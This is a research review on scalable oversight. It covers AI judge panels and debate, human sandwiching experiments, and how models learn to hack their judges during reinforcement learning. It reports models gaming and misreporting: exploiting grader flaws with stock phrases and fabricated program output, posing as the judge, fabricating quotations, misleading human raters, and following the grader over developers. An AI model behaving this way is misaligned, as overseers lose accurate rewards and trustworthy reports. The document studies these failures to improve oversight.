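Discussion among AI judges can do harm. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judges largely went along with the majority, whether or not it was right. Using seven judges instead of three made no reliable difference.

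When seven judges came from different model families and had different personas, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the earlier finding that a second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The experiment doesn't show whether the different models or the different personas helped, because it changed both together.

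An overseer would do well to collect separate verdicts from people or models that differ from one another, and to count them before any of the judges confer. This takes little effort, though the evidence that it helps is still limited.

### Holding out against persuasion

In all of these debates, both sides had the same rules and no special tricks. But a system trying to get a particular verdict could adapt its style to the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side does this and the facts stay the same.

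They wrote debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had a plain version, and versions in which one side used one of four techniques:

- *Anchoring* puts a chosen piece of information first, so that it colours everything after it.
- *Fallacies* are arguments that sound reasonable but don't follow, such as treating two options as the only ones.
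- *Jargon* dresses up an argument in technical or legal language.
- *Verbosity* makes the argument longer.

The truthful side used the technique in some debates and the other side used it in others, so Liu and colleagues could separate the persuasive effect of the technique from that of the truth. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the guilty suspect, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

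The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. If judges would split evenly in a plain debate, about 59% would side with a debater who used one of the techniques. The shift didn't depend on which side was telling the truth.

The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, because each technique was tested on only a fraction of the participants. The study therefore supports the claim that these techniques work as a group, but not that any particular one does, or that verbosity has a larger effect than jargon.

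The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so an average attempt at the same techniques might have less effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to win or told them about the person judging, and doing either could make manipulation stronger.

The shift is about half as large as the improvement that Carro and colleagues found from debate. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the rough comparison suggests that a dishonest debater could undo a good part of the benefit with style alone if its opponent argued plainly. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used the techniques, where the effects might cancel out.

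Noticing the manipulation seemed to help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict. People who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased, so their verdict could partly explain why they identified that side. Only 11% of participants could name the technique.

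People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a gap larger than the effect of the techniques. However, the speaking order was fixed for each story, so the truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in two others, and one pair may just have been easier. Carro and colleagues dealt with this problem by showing each debate in both orders, which an overseer could easily do too.

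Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence made them more accurate, since careful readers may be more likely both to look for it and to judge correctly. An easy way to test this would be to tell half of the judges to look for physical evidence.

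#### Learning whom to trust

A judge who deals with the same system many times could learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a single AI adviser, an arrangement close to consultancy. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the adviser. The adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

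When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust their adviser. They followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. They could not tell from the conversations alone which kind of adviser they had. Arguing for the truth gave the adviser an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers.

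In this setting, people resisted a bad adviser less by seeing through its arguments than by finding out how earlier advice had turned out. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking resisted better, and flattery was the technique most closely linked to successful persuasion. But feedback had a much larger effect than the persuasive power of the truth. This is awkward for scalable oversight, which is mainly meant for tasks where nobody can supply the correct answer. An overseer could still mix in questions with known answers and track the system's accuracy, although a system that recognised those questions could behave well on them and badly elsewhere.

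Persuasion is also something AI systems already do well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with British policy proposals and then chatted with a person or an AI model that tried to change their minds. The AI model moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did, and 5.6 points further than participants chosen for their persuasiveness in a four-round tournament. This suggests that overseers need more resistance to persuasion than they used to, though it doesn't show that AI models can talk people out of the truth, because the study measured opinions rather than answers to questions with a right answer.

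### Which skills the experiments separate

An experiment can show that a particular skill matters only if it changes that skill, or the demands on it, while leaving the judge's other abilities alone. Liu and colleagues come closest to doing this for persuasion. They varied the style of the arguments, kept the facts the same, and assigned debates to people without regard to ability. Jones and colleagues did something similar with feedback. Both studies identify conditions under which judges go wrong, but neither shows whether smarter judges make fewer of these mistakes, or whether someone could learn to avoid them without becoming more capable in general.

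Prior belief is clearly not the same as intelligence, and Carro and colleagues measured it for each person. But the participants brought their own beliefs, so those with the true general belief may also have known more about science.

Telling right answers from wrong ones and solving problems are separate skills. Gemini 3 Flash is the best example, as it could rarely solve puzzles but judged them well with a critic's help, though much of that success was due to the critic. When Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge, they used a larger model, which was presumably better at many things at once.

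Checking a critic's claims is the skill hardest to separate from general ability. The judges that checked reliably were also generally the more capable models, and the two that stopped checking were small. The debate game of Engels and colleagues has the same problem, because judges with higher general ratings did better. A better experiment would take two judges that solve problems equally well, train one to run its own test on every disputed claim, and give both a critic that is sometimes wrong. If the trained judge did clearly better, an overseer could learn to check claims without having to keep up with the system at everything else.

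## When the overseen system is trained against its judge

In most of these experiments, researchers had not trained the debaters on their judges' verdicts. But developers also use judges to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers many questions, a judge gives each answer a score, called the *reward*, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A judge that is good enough to check a fixed set of answers may not be good enough for training, because training pushes the model toward any answer the judge accepts, including wrong ones.

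*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A small model in training had to find the total. It correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with almost five times as many parameters, gave the solution 0.82 out of 1 and passed it.

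A single mistake like this is an ordinary false acceptance. *Judge hacking* occurs when rewards for such answers train the system to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

### Why a good record on fixed answers is not enough

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer, 20% of wrong answers written plainly, and all wrong answers written confidently. A model is right 60% of the time when it writes plainly and 30% when it writes confidently. Before training, 2% of its answers are confident, and the judge accepts about 23% of its wrong answers.

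But the judge accepts every confident answer and only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of the plain ones, so training favours the confident style. If the model ends up always using it, the judge accepts every answer, and the model's accuracy falls from 59% to 30%. The judge hasn't changed, and the original estimate of 23% was correct for the answers the model gave at the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the same point about reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on answers that it scores far too highly.

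Random errors do less harm, because a model can't learn to trigger them. Let f be the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer and r the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − f − r.

With f = 0.2 and r = 0.1, J is 0.7, and training still pushes towards right answers, though more weakly. At J = 0 the judge provides no signal to learn from, and below 0 it rewards wrong answers.

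*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one, a model trained with the judge's verdicts reversed for 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were right. Models vary in how much error they tolerate, however, and another model collapsed with 30% of verdicts reversed.

Systematic errors can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding specific flaws to a perfect judge. One flawed version of the judge accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, still did most of its arithmetic properly, and stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under the perfect judge. When the word was "python", the model learned to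 write something like a computer program and make up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

A judge that accepted near misses also held training back. Within about 50 steps, nearly all the model's wrong answers were close enough to pass, so further training did little to make it more precise. By contrast, a judge that rejected correct answers in one format only delayed learning, because the model stopped using that format. The initial error rate didn't predict any of these outcomes, and a type of false acceptance that was rare at first could still ruin the training.

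An overseer who supplies rewards therefore needs to know which kinds of wrong answer they will accept and whether the system can produce them on purpose. Some of these wrong answers are very crude. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that too readily accepted stock opening phrases. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

#### What theory says about imperfect judges

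A reward is *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, when the range of possible behaviours is large enough, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank behaviours exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that rank them all equally. If there are only finitely many possible behaviours, some imperfect rewards are generally both useful and unhackable. The theorem implies that a flawed judge usually can't be made safe against an unlimited search, though it doesn't show that training will find a given flaw.

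*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a wrong answer even when it scores lower than the right one, as long as its score is above the model's current average.

Theories of debate that allow for systematic human error have to assume some limit on it. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how to decide what the limit is.

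### Reward models and human raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. They then optimised a language model for the small models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the true score, given by the large model, rose at first and then fell.

When the optimisation consisted of generating n answers and picking the highest-scoring one, the true score closely followed the formula

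true score = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the model would normally give. The number α measures how quickly the true score improves at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The true score peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the distance at which the score peaks and the improvement at that peak.

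Larger reward models led to higher true scores. The size of the model being optimised made little difference. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated them by almost the same amount. This suggests that the judge's quality matters more than the capability gap, though two sizes are limited evidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in training methods without a separate reward model.

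People can be misled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with standard methods and did not instruct them to mislead. They then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training, giving them three minutes for an answer about a long passage and ten minutes for a program.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the passage task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

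These people had no part in the training, which used automatic rewards. For programs, the models were rewarded for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The models learned to pass easy tests, which was enough to convince people who also used easy tests. Judges with more time might have done much better, but the study didn't test this.

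A model can also learn to exploit its judge on less factual tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained against a judge that compares two answers learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, the judge on a public test, tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and therefore to favour that answer.

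### Training with an opponent

A critic might protect the judge from being hacked. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

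In some runs, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In others, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy and, in a separate run, as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
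|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge.

The gain at the peak is small, but what happened afterwards matters more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model started adding comments to its solutions that posed as the judge's or an opponent's, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

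Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The model hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised the model's accuracy nearly to the level it reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

Two other ideas failed. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the model write in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later. Breaking work into small pieces may therefore not protect a judge unless something also directs the judge to the faulty piece.

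#### Critics can hack the judge too

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time. According to the team's post, the model's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, critics used bold type and capital letters for emphasis, and against the weakened judge they made up quotations. Telling critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the reward favoured attacking those solutions.

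Kenton and colleagues keep only the model's first answer after training, so they can accept some dishonesty from the critic if the solutions still improve.

Wells, Velja and colleagues found something similar in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). Their critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, a critic would first agree that a solution was correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, though this happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

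The solver's accuracy still rose during training. One likely reason is that the training program compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. If harsh criticism lowers the chance of acceptance from 80% to 30% for correct solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones, correct solutions still receive higher rewards on average. But the judge would be little help in deciding which answers to accept after training. The main results come from a single run of each method, so they are only an early indication.

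It isn't clear whether the critic has to be trained. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by generating many answers and picking those a weak judge scored highest. On programming problems, stronger selection lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone. Adding an untrained critic fixed this, and selecting for more persuasive critiques made no clear difference. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics were no better than no critic. Full training applies far more pressure than picking the best of 20 answers, so a model may eventually learn to get wrong answers past a fixed critic too. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 questions in their main experiments.

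### Capability gap or judge quality?

The Google DeepMind team suspects that strong optimisation will find flaws in "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training process prevents it. If so, a system could hack even an overseer that was better than it at everything. It would still be useful to know what makes hacking faster or slower.

On the *gap account*, hacking gets worse as the system's ability increasingly exceeds its judge's, so the overseer has to keep improving along with the system. On the *judge account*, hacking depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever the system's ability, so a high enough level of judging skill could be enough for a given task.

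Kenton and colleagues' result with a weakened judge fits both accounts, because weakening a judge lowers its quality and also widens the gap. To separate the two accounts, Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. The judges saw each school mathematics problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer.

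Wang measured how deeply the model fooled its judge with

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepted later. If a judge goes from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 86%, h is 0.59 / 0.73, or about 0.8.

Judges that were better at the start were less deeply fooled by the end. The correlation between h and the judge's initial AUC, which measures how well it scores right answers above wrong ones, was −0.69, with a plausible range of −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between h and the gap was only −0.30, and its range included zero.

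Wang also planned two comparisons in advance. In each, the judge with the larger lead over its model should have held out at least as long if the gap account were right. (The lead here is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the model's accuracy.)

| Comparison | Model and judge (billions of parameters) | Judge's lead at the start | Training steps until h reached 0.5 | Final h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
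| A | 0.5 and 3 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5 and 7 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5 and 3 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and was fooled to a greater degree. This contradicts the gap account, at least for these pairings.

The study still can't formally separate the accounts. With only two trained models, the gap is the judge's score minus one of two constants, so the gap and the judge's quality largely rise and fall together. The two could be equally correlated with h.

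Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged. The one exception, with 0.6 billion parameters, could solve 58.5% of the problems, close to the 61% solved by the model it judged. The study has no clear case of a judge much weaker than the system, which is the long-run worry. Wang cites 2022 research by Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes after a sudden jump in ability. That finding favours the gap account.

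#### Measuring judge quality separately

The two accounts are also hard to separate. Wang measured each judge's AUC on the answers of the model it would be judging. The four judges he paired with both models all had a lower AUC on the larger model's answers. The smallest of them, for example, scored 0.74 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.68 on the larger one. A low AUC can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the model's errors are hard to spot, and how hard they are to spot depends partly on the gap.

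A better experiment would train perhaps five models, from much weaker to much stronger than the judges, and pair each one with every judge. It would measure the quality of all the judges on one shared set of answers. The accounts make different predictions:

| What changes | Gap account | Judge account |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model, with the same judge | Faster and deeper hacking | Little change |
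| A better judge and a stronger model, with the same gap | Little change | Slower and shallower hacking |

The judges should come from one family, because judges of similar size from different makers can differ a lot. In Wang's study, the final h for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Ideally, researchers would also train some judges to check better without making them better at solving problems.

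Even on the judge account, a judge's quality would have to include more than its accuracy on ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges trained for checking were more accurate than general models on fixed answers, yet a model trained against them could still learn to hack them. Judges also differ in how often they accept meaningless text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted single symbols or stock opening phrases about 81% of the time, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o. An overseer who chooses a judge only by its accuracy would miss this difference.

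### Models that learn to follow the grader

Besides exploiting a particular flaw, a system can learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

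Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, which told one copy that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and told the other the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model's behavior changes to match the grader's supposed preference, even though the leadership supposedly prefers the opposite, the model is following the grader.

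They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an honesty test with an obvious grader could have given a reassuring result.

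On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, developers and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties. This suggests that the models had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

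The experiments used mostly coding tasks, and the o3 versions were not the ones OpenAI released. The documents may also have made one side more persuasive in ways the researchers didn't notice. But when they tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it correctly identified that party.

An overseer who judges every training answer correctly may still be unable to train reward-seeking out of a model, because a model that anticipates the verdicts earns high rewards. That model may behave differently later, when no grader is present or the grader is easier to fool. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned.

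## Domain knowledge and the sandwiching experiments

A judge can be alert and hard to persuade and still approve a wrong answer because they don't know the subject. Domain knowledge is also where AI models have most clearly overtaken people. Sandwiching experiments test how well people who lack that knowledge can oversee a model.

### Practising while experts can still mark the results

Researchers would like to practise supervising systems that are more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, but no such system is available. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested starting with models that exceed some people at some tasks. Her example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But by default it imitated a random internet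 user, and someone without medical training had no obvious way to get its best advice or to tell whether they had got it.

A sandwiching experiment places the model between non-experts, who supervise it, and experts, who mark the result. For example, people who can't program might try to get good programs from a coding model, or people who speak only English might use a dictionary to supervise translations from French.

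The experts must stay out of the process until the end, because otherwise the experiment would only show that expert knowledge helps. Cotra hoped that methods developed this way would keep working once no expert could check the results. If the same method works in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, she sees no particular reason why it should fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This argument is more convincing for a small step past expert level than for a large one. Cotra also concedes that her proposed projects weren't designed to detect a model that behaves well only while people are supervising it.

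A commenter on Cotra's essay thought people had been failing at this problem for centuries. The commenter's example was a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter expected an owner who also knew the law to get a much better contract.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a similar situation in software. People without the relevant expertise steer a model that writes the requirements for a program, and an expert who took no part in writing them evaluates the requirements. The people steering still know what they want the program to do, which the model doesn't. A model could know everything about software and still have to ask them. With exam questions, however, a model can come to know everything its overseer knows.

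### People and a chatbot in 2022

Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version of the experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, which they could question however they liked. The experiment used answer keys instead of experts.

One set of questions came from the MMLU exams, which range from high-school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading one of these stories usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. (A commenter on Cotra's essay had suggested this trick of turning capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time.)

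| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score on its own. Participants said they had learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each option separately, resetting the conversation each time so that it couldn't repeat itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for that quotation in the text.

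The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because both outscored the model without help, one with 84% on the exams and the other with 89% on the stories. That made sense for an experiment about people who need help, but it left out the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer in real use usually can't.

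The four assisted people's combined votes were often overconfident. They reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts to see whether cross-examining the chatbot explained the high scores.

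On the exam questions, people wrote an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they wrote none. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right. At that rate, five more messages would correspond to a drop from an 80% chance to about 74%. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The same patterns appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

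The long conversations may not have caused the mistakes, since hard questions lead to both more messages and more wrong answers. But the pattern suggests people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This would have raised their scores even if they couldn't judge the model's answers at all.

A rough calculation shows that it could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know some answers for certain and guess the others, with a one-in-four chance of being right. A score of 57.2% then means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they copy the model on the other 57%, and it is right 57.2% of the time there too, their score is

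0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

The actual score was 75.4%. It matched the prediction so closely partly by luck. People and models tend to find the same questions hard, which would lower the predicted score, while asking the model to reason first would raise it. Participants also sent about five messages per question, so they did more than copy the model's first answer, but the extra effort may have added very little.

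This strategy only works while the person knows things that the model doesn't. In a made-up example, a person answering 100 questions alone knows 40 answers and guesses the other 60, scoring about 55. The person then works with three successively better models, copying the model's answer whenever unsure.

| | Early model | Better model | Late model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 40 questions the person knows | 24 | 36 | 40 |
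| Right on the other 60 | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| Model alone | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Person and model together | 76 | 84 | 90 |
| Model's errors that the person corrects | 16 of 40 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The person's contribution is the number of questions they know the answer to and the model gets wrong. With the late model, that number is zero, and the person approves all ten of its errors. Yet the joint score is higher than ever, so someone looking only at that score might conclude that oversight was improving.

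#### Why the stories were different

Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy on the story questions. Nobody could know the answers in advance, because the stories were fiction and participants didn't have time to read them in full. They had to get information from the model and could check it by searching the text.

The calculation used for the exam questions gives 72% here, below the 76.8% that people scored. With four participants the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with them doing some real checking. The story results are therefore better evidence for oversight than the exam results. They show that people can check a model's work when they lack time but could otherwise have done the task themselves. They are weaker evidence about people who wouldn't understand the text however long they had.

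### When the person knows less than the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, in which participants were unlikely to know much that the model didn't. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. Each question had two options, and the researchers chose questions so that the model would answer 75% of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, with GPT-3.5 available to talk to. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

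| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

People did better after talking to the model, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. For those who had read both arguments, the gap between their performance and the model's was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

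*Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, has enough detail to show what went wrong. The model's initial answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, who corrected 72 of these errors. But the overall accuracy implies that they failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

In general, let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that people correct and r the share of its right answers that they overturn. People improve on the model only if

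(1 − a) × c > a × r.

If a model is right 75% of the time, c has to be more than three times r. Here it was about twice r (37.5% against roughly 18%). If a model is right 95% of the time, c has to be more than 19 times r. The overseer of a better model therefore has to make far fewer false rejections, even if the model's errors are no harder to spot.

Not all of the 72 successes involved good judgment. In 20 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the person made a slip, learned nothing useful or had some other source. In the remaining 40, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived competently or whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

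Reading both arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but the result is consistent with the debate experiments with human judges.

General reasoning ability made little difference. People who did better on a numeracy test were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), and scores on two of the other three reasoning tests were not clearly related to accuracy. But four questions per person is a noisy measure of accuracy, so the true relationships may be stronger.

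#### Research that made people surer

People in the second experiment had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each one, they gave an initial estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always right.

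Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. In one Lojban question, the two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed in a single word, and the suggestions included looking up both words.

The suggestions didn't help. People who had them scored 73%, people who didn't scored 74%, and the model scored 75%. In the first of two rounds, people with the suggestions were slightly less accurate than people without them. Legal, medical and language experts later reviewed the suggestions for the questions the model had got wrong, and judged only 39% of those suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

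After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant explained that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Confidence also rose in the second round, when each right answer earned a $15 bonus.

Some increase is reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong. If the model is right 75% of the time and a search would expose one wrong answer in five, then finding nothing should raise confidence to

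0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

If the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding no problem justifies about 94% confidence in the answer. People can judge how much a search that finds nothing should reassure them only if they know how likely it was to reveal a problem, which is hard to estimate in an unfamiliar field. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants seem to have treated support for any part of the model's answer as support for its conclusion.

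The longer paper also describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have pulled everyone towards its level, helping weak researchers and holding strong ones back. But the group was tiny and not randomly assigned, so this is only suggestive. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did worse with AI help if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves. An overseer could easily do the research before looking at the answer.

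#### How far the results reach

These experiments tested simple forms of help and used models that are now several generations old. Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. But they knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had beaten *open consultancy*, where a leading model argues for the answer it chooses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

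A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found something similar. Combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than either alone when the people were better. Both sets of findings make sense if a person contributes mainly by knowing things the AI doesn't. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) looks for such contributions in fact-checking by combining human ratings with those of an AI that is already more accurate than a typical human rater.

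### Ruling out one option

An overseer can sometimes use knowledge that is too narrow to answer the question. A cardiologist who can't tell what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments without knowing any of the right answers.

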